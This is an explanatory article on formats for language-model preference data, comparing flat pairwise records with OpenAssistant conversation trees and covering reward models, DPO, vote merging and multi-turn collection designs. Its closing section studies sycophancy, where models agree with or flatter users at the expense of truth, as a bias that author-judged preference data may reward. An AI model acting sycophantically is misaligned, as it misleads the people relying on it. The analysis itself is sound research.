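# Conversation trees and pairwise comparisons as formats for preference data

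## How preference data trains a language model

Preference data are records of which of two or more replies a judge, human or machine, preferred. Developers of language models use them late in training, once a model can produce fluent text, to steer it towards replies that people want. The records come in two main formats. Most datasets store separate pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Others store branching conversations, in which the same message gets several replies, a judge ranks them, and the conversation continues from more than one of them. The training methods are largely the same for both.

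### Prompts, replies and threads

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it produces is the reply. In a conversation, the prompt grows with each turn. Before its third reply, the model receives the user's three messages and its own first two replies, in order. Everything before a reply is its history. A thread is a path from the first prompt to any given message, with user and assistant taking turns.

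A model fresh from training on web text does not reliably answer questions. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, such a model may simply go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with example replies. Training raises the probability of each token in the example reply, given the prompt, and ignores the tokens of the prompt itself. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, extend this to a conversation of $K$ turns by adding up one term per reply:

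$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y^k \mid x^1, y^1, \ldots, x^k)$$

Here $x^k$ is the user's $k$-th message and $y^k$ is the reply to it. A single pass over the thread gives all $K$ terms, so long conversations pose no special problem at this stage. The drawback is that somebody has to write the good replies, and the model only learns to imitate them, with no examples of a reply marked as the worse of two.

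Comparisons supply that information and take less effort to collect. Both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one, which Lambert counts among the main reasons preference data works. A judge can compare two replies, rate each reply, or rank a list of $K$ replies.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that made preference data standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example replies to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies earned higher scores from the reward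 model. The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A reward model is usually a language model with a different ending. Developers take off the last layer, which picks the next token, and put in one that outputs a single number. The prompt and the reply go in together, and the number that comes out is the reply's score. But the judges never gave any scores, only preferences, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For replies $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$, with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$:

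$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives $A$ a score of 2 and $B$ a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose $A$ about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

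Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the pairwise loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose $A$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $B$. Training pushes the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The reward model therefore learns very little from a pair that it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

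The rule is probabilistic because judges disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If two labellers judged independently and every pair had the same score difference, that rate would mean each labeller picked the higher-scoring reply about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6. In real data the difference varies, so some pairs are easy to judge and others are close to a coin flip.

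Scores of 12 and 11 would have given exactly the same prediction as 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes no preference. They also prove that all scores shifted this way lead to the same optimal model, so the shift does no harm when the aim is the best reply to a given prompt. It matters more in conversations, where the history is part of the prompt. Scores for first replies and scores for second replies can be shifted by different amounts, so the pairwise loss does not determine whether a score of 2 at the first turn is better or worse than a score of 1 at the second.

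Although the reward model trains on pairs, it scores each reply on its own afterwards, as Xiao and Zhu point out, and reinforcement learning relies on that. The language model writes a reply to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximise includes a penalty:

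$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $d$ grows as the reply becomes likelier than it was before reinforcement learning began. In its definition, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards text unlike anything the judges compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

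For InstructGPT, each round of this process consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. The prompt might contain earlier turns, but the score didn't depend on what the user would write next. This suited the data, since chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected for comparison.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above and worked out which model maximises it. Rearranging that solution gives the score of a reply in terms of the language model, as $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the language model can be trained directly on the pairwise loss. Each step makes the preferred reply more likely relative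 to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model has the two in the wrong order. In controlled comparisons DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler.

Preference training has since become one of several stages. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and that stage has grown much faster. The preference stage has grown too. According to Lambert, the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used around a million preference pairs. In most of the popular open datasets, a strong language model now does the judging. Preference data is now used largely for requests whose responses no program can mark right or wrong.

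### The same judgements in two formats

Suppose a user writes that a houseplant is dying and asks what to do. Reply A gives general advice about light, water and soil. Reply B asks how often the user waters the plant. Reply C wrongly advises keeping the plant in a dark cupboard until it recovers. A judge ranks A first, B second and C third, with A first because it gives the user something to do at once.

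The conversation now continues from both A and B. After A, the user answers that the plant already has all of this, and reply D suggests new soil. After B, the user answers that the plant gets water every day. Two replies follow: E explains that the roots are probably too wet and should dry out, while F recommends plant food. The judge prefers E. With U1 for the user's opening message, U2 for the answer to A and U3 for the answer to B, the flat format stores these judgements as four separate records:

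| Record | Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U1 | A | B |
| 2 | U1 | A | C |
| 3 | U1 | B | C |
| 4 | U1, B, U3 | E | F |

A flat format is a dataset of pairwise comparisons with no links between the records. Training software uses a layout close to the one above. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, in the manual for the training library TRL, gives a preference record the fields "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". The prompt can be a list of messages, each with its role, so record 4 is ordinary even though it comes from the middle of a conversation. Some files have no prompt field and repeat the conversation history in both the chosen and rejected texts. A function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* then recovers the prompt by taking the longest opening the two texts share.

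As a conversation tree, the same material looks like this:

```
U1  The plant is dying
├── A  General advice                     rank 1 of 3
│   └── U2  The plant has all of this
│       └── D  Try new soil               no sibling
├── B  Question about watering            rank 2 of 3
│   └── U3  Water every day
│       ├── E  Let the roots dry out      rank 1 of 2
│       └── F  Add plant food             rank 2 of 2
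└── C  Keep it in a dark cupboard         rank 3 of 3
```

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) defined this structure for a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. Each node is a message, and the root is the opening prompt. Any message may have several replies from the other side, and each assistant reply is ranked among its siblings, the other replies to the same message. Every path down from the root is a thread, so U1, B, U3, E reads as an ordinary conversation in which the user learns what is probably wrong.

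The tree stores each of its nine messages once. The flat records repeat U1 four times and B three times, and they omit U2 and D because D had no competing reply to be compared with. A program could regroup records 1 to 3 by their shared prompt, but it could not determine whether one judge had ranked three replies in one sitting or three judges had each compared two. The tree also shows in one place that B lost to A and that B led to the question E answered well, while the flat records separate these facts.

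None of this changes the loss. To train a reward model or run DPO on a tree as described above, somebody must first convert the ranks within each group of siblings into comparisons, using the thread above them as the prompt. In this example, that produces the same four records. Any advantage of trees must come from what data people collect, how training groups the comparisons, or some use of the continuations outside the pairwise loss.

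The choice between the formats therefore depends on three questions. The first is what each format records about multi-turn conversations. The judge ranked A above B before anyone knew where B would lead, and the tree keeps the later turns without revising that rank. The second is how rankings become pairs, since one ordering of A, B and C gives three comparisons that are not independent judgements. The third is which format gets more from the same labelling effort. The hours that went into writing, continuing and ranking this one tree could have gone into single comparisons on several unrelated prompts, and it is not obvious which is the better use of them.

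## How a conversation tree is collected and stored

The houseplant example follows the structure of OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset whose collection is well documented. The published material includes the messages, the software settings and the instructions to contributors. Volunteers began writing through a website in January 2023. By the first release in April, Kilcher and colleagues counted more than 13,500 volunteers, who had completed over 625,000 small tasks in total.

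### What the file records

Kilcher and colleagues call the two roles in a conversation "prompter" and "assistant" because they use "user" for the volunteers. A person or a machine can take either role. People wrote 152,867 of the 161,443 messages in the first release, and language models generated 8,576. Even if all of those were assistant replies, people wrote about 88% of the assistant replies. For InstructGPT, by contrast, contractors ranked the outputs of models.

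OpenAssistant's *Data Schemas*, the project's design document, gives each node of a tree a text, a role, a list of the messages that answer it, and metadata such as labels and rankings. An ordinary conversation without branches fits this definition too, as a tree in which every message has at most one answer. So does a single question with five alternative answers. In the released files, the main fields of a message are these:

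| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| message_id | The message's own identifier |
| parent_id | The identifier of the message it answers; empty for an opening prompt |
| message_tree_id | The identifier of the opening prompt |
| role | Prompter or assistant |
| rank | The reply's place among its siblings |
| labels | Reviewers' ratings for quality, humour and so on, with the number of reviewers |

The best reply has rank 0, so the numbers are one lower than in the houseplant tree. OpenAssistant (2023) distributes the messages in two layouts. In one, each message contains its replies, which in turn contain their own. The other is a plain table with one message per row. Its parent_id column links each reply to the message it answers, so a program can rebuild the whole tree. This makes the table different from the flat format of preference data, although the two look similar.

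### Separate tasks for separate volunteers

The website split the work into single steps instead of asking one volunteer to write a whole conversation, and it advanced many trees at once. The project therefore kept every finished step even if the volunteer never came back.

Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project had to draw lots to decide which ones would continue. Replying as the assistant took more effort, often including outside research, and earned more points on the site's leaderboards. Volunteers who replied as the prompter had no strict quality standard to meet, but Kilcher and colleagues wanted variety from them, such as a request for clarification, a change to the original request or a new direction. Other volunteers reviewed messages, flagging spam and rule violations and rating quality on a five-point scale. The last task was to rank the assistant replies to a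 message.

This division of labour means that the "user" in a thread can be several people, and it may be that none of them wanted the answer. The first tree in the released table opens with a request for an introduction to monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The volunteer who wrote the top-ranked answer also wrote the user's next message, "Now explain it to a dog". Follow-ups in this dataset are therefore partly invented, and are weak evidence of how a real user would have reacted to a reply.

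For the ranking task, the page showed the thread up to a given message and the competing replies to it, which the volunteer dragged into order. It did not show any messages that other volunteers had already written after those replies. The instructions put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones, and to ignore length. They could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which a ranking alone would not record.

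The people doing the ranking were not representative of the public. Among the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of contributors also did a large share of the work.

### From a prompt to a complete tree

Several volunteers review an opening prompt before the tree can grow, because dozens of later tasks may depend on it. If they find spam or unsuitable content, the software aborts the tree. Otherwise the tree enters its growing state, and the software hands out tasks until the tree reaches its target size. OpenAssistant's documentation page *Get Message Tree State* lists ten possible states, including one for prompts waiting in the lottery, one for ranking, and one for trees in a ranking backlog. The software can release a tree from this backlog when a language runs short of ranking tasks.

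Moderators can halt a tree at any point. The software halts a tree automatically when more than 25 volunteers have skipped replying to a message in that tree. It also deletes any reply that collects more than four red flags.

The first release contained 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 were complete, meaning that volunteers had supplied all the messages and moderation had finished. The complete trees held 92,365 of the 161,443 messages. Of the 55,529 incomplete trees, 52,159 (94%) consisted of a single prompt waiting in the lottery. The completion rate was low mostly because people liked writing prompts, and very few conversations stopped halfway. The file OpenAssistant recommends for training has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages, and leaves out spam and deleted messages. The full release covers 35 languages, though English and Spanish account for 71% of the messages.

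### The nine-message tree

Kilcher and colleagues published the settings in force when they wrote their paper. A message could have at most two replies, the software collected one user follow-up per assistant reply, and the target was nine messages per tree. If volunteers fill the tree level by level, it looks like this:

| Level | Messages | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 0 |
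| Replies to the prompt | 2 | 1 |
| Follow-ups, one to each reply | 2 | 0 |
| Replies to the follow-ups | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 |

Under these settings, every ranking is a single pair, so the tree contains no full rankings of several replies, which are often considered a main attraction of the format. The tree holds three comparisons, two of them at the second turn, and a flat dataset could store the same three with their histories.

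A tree may not have the shape shown in the table. When the software assigns reply tasks, it favours messages with fewer than two replies, which helps to complete the pairs. But a tree could still reach nine messages with three second-turn replies and one further follow-up, and contain only two pairs.

The same settings required three reviews of every message and three rankings of every group of siblings. One full tree therefore took 45 tasks (9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings) and produced three ranked pairs. If all 10,968 complete trees had this shape, they would hold 32,904 pairs. The volunteers also produced example replies for supervised fine-tuning and a large set of quality ratings.

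Moderation can undo much of this work. When the project deletes a message, it must also delete everything below it, however good, because those messages respond to something that is no longer there. Suppose moderators remove one of the two first-turn replies in a nine-message tree. Its follow-up and the two replies to that follow-up are deleted too, four messages in all. The other first-turn reply no longer has a sibling, and the tree loses two of its three pairs, whereas removing one record from a flat dataset loses one comparison.

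The settings changed during collection, and the released trees vary more than the table above shows. The monopsony tree, from February 2023, has twelve messages. Its opening prompt and a later message each have three ranked replies, and one assistant reply has two user follow-ups, twice what the published settings allow. In the next tree in the file, the opening prompt is a Spanish question about Piaget's stages of development, and it also has three ranked replies. Ranks start at 0 and the highest in the table is 15, so volunteers must have ranked at least sixteen replies to some message.

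Groups of that size were probably rare. Outside the lottery, the first release has 39,670 prompter messages and 69,614 assistant replies, or about 1.75 replies per prompter message. That average includes messages with one reply or none, so groups of two or three siblings were probably typical.

### Merging several rankings into one

Volunteers disagree, so the project collected several rankings of each group and merged them. With two replies and three rankers, this is simply a majority vote. Three or more replies need a rule, and Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It has four steps:

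1. For each pair of replies, count how many rankers preferred each one. The reply with more votes wins the pair, and its number of votes is the strength of the win.
2. Sort the wins from strongest to weakest.
3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from each winner to the loser. Skip any arrow that would complete a loop.
4. Take the reply that no arrow points to and put it first. Remove it along with its arrows, and repeat with the rest.

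Kilcher and colleagues give an example in which two rankers choose the order A, B, C and a third chooses B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, but only two prefer A to B. The method draws arrows from A to C and from B to C, then adds the weaker arrow from A to B, which doesn't create a loop. No arrow points to A, so A is first. Once A is removed, no arrow points to B, so B is second and C is last.

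Loops arise because a group can have circular preferences even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose seven people rank three replies:

| Rankers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Seven rankers prefer reply A to reply B by 5 votes to 2, B to reply C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. Every reply loses to another one, so there is no obvious winner. Ranked pairs first accepts the results with the largest margins, A over B and B over C. It then rejects C over A, which has the smallest margin, because it contradicts the other two. The merged order is A, B, C, although most rankers preferred C to A.

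With only three rankers, as in the published settings, the method cannot resolve a loop among three replies in this way. Such a loop requires one ranker for each of the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, or for each of the three reverse orders. Every win is then 2 to 1, so no arrow is weaker than the others. The merged order depends on which arrow the software processes last, and the description by Kilcher and colleagues includes no rule for ties. A loop of three replies can have a single weakest arrow only if there are at least seven rankers.

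Even without loops, merging discards information. If three rankers all prefer A to B, or only two of them do, the file shows the same thing: A has the better rank. This matters for a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry model treats the share of votes as evidence about the size of the score difference. If each of the three votes in a 2-to-1 split became a separate comparison, the best fit would be the score difference at which the model predicts A two times in three:

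$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

The merged rank produces one comparison, which A won. Considered alone, that comparison has a pairwise loss that keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, just as it would after a unanimous vote. In practice, other comparisons limit the gap. Kilcher and colleagues could also add a term to the loss to stop the scores from drifting too far apart.

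The reviewers' quality ratings provide some of the information that the ranks leave out. In the monopsony tree, the three replies to the opening prompt have average quality ratings of 0.92, 0.83 and 0.83, in order of rank. The second and third replies are closer in rated quality than the first and second, which the ranks alone don't show. But the ratings come from separate reviews of single messages, so they don't show how many rankers preferred one reply to another.

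### Reading threads and siblings back out

OpenAssistant's *oasst data*, the guide to the project's file format, uses a ten-message tree as an example. It begins with the question why one cannot divide by zero. With P for prompter messages and R for assistant replies, it has this shape:

```
P1  Why can't we divide by 0?
├── R1
│   └── P2  Why did we create a definition?
│       ├── R3
│       └── R4
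└── R2
    └── P3  Math is confusing
        ├── R5
        ├── R6
        └── R7
```

A program recovers a thread by starting at the thread's last message and following the parent identifiers upwards. From R7 it reaches P3, then R2, then P1. Reversing the list gives the conversation in reading order. The tree contains five threads that run from the opening prompt to a final reply.

To produce preference data, the program instead groups assistant messages that have the same parent and sorts each group by rank. Here the groups are R1 and R2; R3 and R4; and R5, R6 and R7. The program then attaches the thread up to and including the parent, which for the last group is P1, R2, P3. The project's design document defines a ranking example the same way, as one thread followed by a list of replies in order of decreasing preference.

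Many users of the dataset only want example conversations for supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025), part of a library for training language models, extracts every thread from the opening prompt to a final message and drops trees that contain only a prompt. It ignores the ranks, so a model learns to imitate the worst reply in a group as much as the best. Branching also makes some replies appear in more threads than others. In the ten-message tree, three threads pass through R2 and one ends in R7. If the loss covers all assistant messages in a thread, the model trains on R2 three times as often as on R7.

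Threads from the same tree also overlap, which makes it easy to contaminate the validation data. If R6's thread were in the training data and R7's in the validation data, the model would already have seen three of the four messages in R7's thread. NVIDIA avoids this by dividing the trees into training and validation sets before extracting any threads. In a flat dataset without tree identifiers, a developer would have to find the records with shared histories before splitting the data.

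Other versions do use the judgements. OpenAssistant's *oasst_top1_2023-08-25* (2023) contains only the best threads. Forgather's *OpenAssistant Dataset*, the documentation of another training library, describes a random walk down each tree that is more likely to take branches with higher quality ratings. Choosing the top-ranked reply at each step does not always produce a good conversation. In the monopsony tree, it leads to the request to explain the concept to a dog, which has no reply in the released table. The longest continuations in that tree follow the reply ranked third.

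### The second release

Volunteers kept contributing after April. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* covers data up to 5 November 2023 in the same format, and breaks down its 70,642 trees by state:

| State | Trees |
|---|---|
| Complete and ready for export | 13,854 |
| Single prompt waiting in the lottery | 44,550 |
| Prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Growing | 3,102 |
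| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 |
| Aborted for low quality | 1,708 |
| Ranking under way | 20 |

The number of trees grew by only 6% from the first release, while the number of messages grew by 29%, to 208,584. Much of the new work evidently went into extending existing prompts, and the lottery queue shrank by more than 7,000. The complete trees contain 135,174 messages, about 9.8 per tree, compared with 8.6 in the corresponding file of the first release. Part of that increase comes from 4,376 messages that OpenAssistant counts as deleted, but the average without them is still 9.4.

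If the earlier trees did not change, the 3,490 additional complete trees average at least twelve messages each. In that case, the project must have used a target above nine messages for part of the later collection, which would allow larger groups of siblings or longer conversations.

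## Formats between a single pair and a full tree

Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, an OpenAssistant message has no more than the two replies in a flat record, but volunteers continued the conversation from both. Dataset designers can therefore choose separately how many replies a message gets and which of them to continue. They also choose how many turns to judge, who writes the replies, and whether the judge compares single replies or whole conversations. Many real datasets combine these choices in ways that place them between a set of unrelated pairs and a full tree.

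### How real datasets combine the choices

A chain of pairs is a small step up from a single pair. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected one for its early assistants. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose the more helpful one. The conversation went on from that reply, and at the next turn the worker chose again. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. With R for the chosen replies and S for the rejected ones, it looks like this:

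```
U1
├── R1  chosen
│   └── U2
│       ├── R2  chosen
│       │   └── U3 ...
│       └── S2  rejected
└── S1  rejected
```

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains conversations from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, with more replies to compare at the first turn than at later ones. Up to four different models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then wrote all the later replies, two per turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Two replies from the same model were more alike than replies from different models, and their scores were closer together, so the clearest contrasts are at the first turn.

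More replies to a message help only if they differ in ways people care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using PRISM's opening prompts. A GPT-4o judge picked the reply closest to a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and the team trained Llama models on those choices. After DPO on PRISM's own replies, which 21 models had written independently, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 56% against its original version on traditional values, where 50% would mean no change. The win rate was 81% with four replies that a single model had written together, under an instruction to represent diverse values. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment measures what a model can learn from each set of replies, not whether people would like the outcome.

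Zhang and colleagues built Meta's Community Alignment dataset from conversations of two to four turns. At every turn, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four replies and the annotator chose one. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from five countries.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has long conversations but only one judgement in each. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took user messages from public ChatGPT logs and had other models write new assistant turns. Two models then answered the last user message, and three to five annotators compared only those answers. The 40,476 samples average 3.5 turns of context. In the flat format, such a sample looks the same as one turn of an Anthropic conversation, although nobody judged its earlier turns.

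All of these datasets record turn-level preferences, which are judgements between possible next replies to the same conversation history. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, can also record conversation-level preferences, which are judgements between two whole conversations. A user writes to two anonymous models at once and votes for the better one, but can keep chatting if the first replies don't settle the choice (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

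Most Arena votes compare single replies. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per vote, so at least 70% of the votes must have followed a single exchange. The longer comparisons probably tend to involve models that are hard to tell apart, since those pairs gave users a reason to continue.

Forum votes cost the least to collect, because people have already written and judged the replies. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, extracted 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. A Reddit discussion is a tree of replies, but Stanford's Human Preferences dataset of 385,000 pairs uses only the top-level comments under a post. Early comments have longer to gather votes, so the Stanford dataset uses pairs in which the later comment has the higher score.

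| Dataset | Replies per message | Turns judged | Replies continued | Writer of the replies | Judge | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2 | Every turn, about 4 | The chosen one | Anthropic's models | Author of the prompts | Replies |
| PRISM | Up to 4, then 2 | Every turn, 3.4 on average | One thread, with the top-rated model | 21 models | Author of the prompts | Replies |
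| Community Alignment | 4 | Every turn, 2 to 4 | One | Llama 3.3 70B | Annotator, who also writes the later prompts | Replies |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | The last | None | 17 models | 3 to 5 other people | Replies |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | One vote, after 1.3 turns on average | Both | More than 50 models | Author of the prompts | Conversations |
| Reddit and Stack Exchange pairs | Many, reduced to pairs | One | None | Forum users | Forum readers | Replies |
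| OpenAssistant, published settings | 2 | Every assistant turn | Both | Mostly volunteers | 3 volunteers per group | Replies |

### What follows a rejected reply

When people judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen reply, according to Lambert. This is natural in a live chat, where few people would want to go on from the answer they liked less. But it means that nobody finds out what the user would have written after the other reply. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, express the dependence this way:

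$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to the user's latest message, $r_t$ is the reply, and $q_{t+1}$ is what the user writes next. A chain of pairs contains samples of $q_{t+1}$ only for the replies that won.

In the houseplant example, a chain would continue only from the general advice (A), not from the question about watering (B). The user would never mention watering the plant every day, so the useful reply E would not exist. The dataset would still record that A beat B, but it would contain no evidence that B might have been the better reply.

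Chatbot Arena continues both replies, but it sends the user's next message to both models. If one reply asks how often the user waters the plant and the other doesn't, "every day" makes sense only as an answer to the first. HelpSteer3-Preference has a similar weakness. Its user messages responded to ChatGPT's original replies, which Wang and colleagues replaced and did not show to the annotators. If the original reply asked about watering and the new one doesn't, the annotators see a user who says "every day" for no apparent reason. A tree avoids this problem if somebody writes a separate follow-up for each branch.

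The choice of which reply to continue also affects the conversation histories a model sees in training. For the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the *more harmful* reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. These conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness ones tended to get better. Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommend continuing mainly from the more beneficial reply.

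That recommendation would remove the mismatch but leave few examples of how to recover after a bad reply. Continuing from both replies would give every topic some histories with the better reply and some with the worse one. However, the number of branches would double at each turn, so four judged turns would require 4 user messages in a chain but 15 in a full tree with two replies to each message.

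### Unrolling a conversation into prompts

To train on a chain, developers commonly turn each judged turn into a prompt of its own, a step Lambert calls unrolling. The conversation in the diagram above, with a third turn added, becomes three records:

| Record | Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U1 | R1 | S1 |
| 2 | U1, R1, U2 | R2 | S2 |
| 3 | U1, R1, U2, R2, U3 | R3 | S3 |

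Record 3 trains the model only on the choice between R3 and S3. Records from late in a conversation seem to work about as well as early ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn and had nearly constant accuracy afterward. But their test conversations came from the same collection process as the training data, so the result gives little evidence about histories that this process rarely produces.

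Lambert warns that unrolling needs care to avoid biasing the training data. One likely bias is towards long conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to vary their conversations between 2 and 10 turns, so a 10-turn conversation yields five times as many prompts as a 2-turn one. The topics and people associated with long conversations then count for more in training.

Varying the number of replies per turn can give turns with more replies a disproportionate share of the pairs. If a developer forms every possible pair, four replies give six pairs and two replies give one. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns, so first turns are 29% of all turns. If every first turn had four replies and every later turn had two, first turns would supply about 71% of the pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn mostly from openings, even though the conversations have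 multiple turns.

Forum data have the same problem, because some questions attract far more answers than others. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), whose questions had about 3.4 answers on average, samples questions uniformly so that posts with many answers do not dominate. *WorldPM* (2025) draws two replies with different vote totals from each post. Either method would also work for conversations. A developer could pick a conversation at random and then one of its turns, although each comparison in a long conversation would then be used less often.

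Sampling does not change the conversation histories in the records. In the example above, the prompt in every later record includes R1 but not S1. A reward model trained on helpfulness chains therefore mostly scores replies in conversations that have gone well so far. In actual use, a language model will sometimes have made a mistake earlier in the conversation, and the reward model will have been trained on few examples of replies that follow one.

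### Whether the author of a prompt should judge the replies

In a chain, the same person usually writes the messages and chooses between the replies. Lambert, inspired by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, asks whether different people should do these two tasks to avoid sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the reply that endorses it, even when a stranger would notice that the opinion is wrong.

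Having one person write the messages and another judge the replies makes live multi-turn collection impractical, as Lambert points out. The writer cannot send a second message until somebody has chosen a reply to the first, so a separate judge would have to be available at every turn. OpenAssistant avoided the wait by splitting the work among volunteers, and Wang and colleagues avoided it by using finished logs, but both methods weaken the link between a reply and the user's next message.

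Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some relevant evidence. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable reply:

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap |
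|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is larger in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, where the judges wrote all the prompts. In Community Alignment, 62,295 of the 90,256 conversations (69%) opened with a prompt prepared in advance, so the annotators' own opinions were less involved. Ties don't fully explain the difference, because even among pairs that differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, but 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

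This fits Schulman's worry but is far from proof of it. The datasets also differ in their models, topics, annotators and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the whole protocol. Some agreement is also correct, as with valid factual claims, where the gap in Anthropic's data was 14.5 points. The gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is more worrying. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Authors judged the replies in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data, so something other than authorship must account for much of the difference between those two. A cleaner test would have authors and strangers judge the same replies under the same instructions.

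Letting authors judge also has an advantage, because they know what they wanted. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement may come from carelessness, and some may come from outsiders misreading what the author wanted. For a model that adapts to individual users, the author's own judgement is the one that matters. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, uses the PRISM data because few other datasets have the features it needs, such as detailed profiles linked to each person's judgements.

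Several people can judge the same sample when none of them wrote the prompt or has to continue the conversation. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each sample that agreed most with one another, and dropped the sample if even those three were far apart. This removes careless judgements, but also questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

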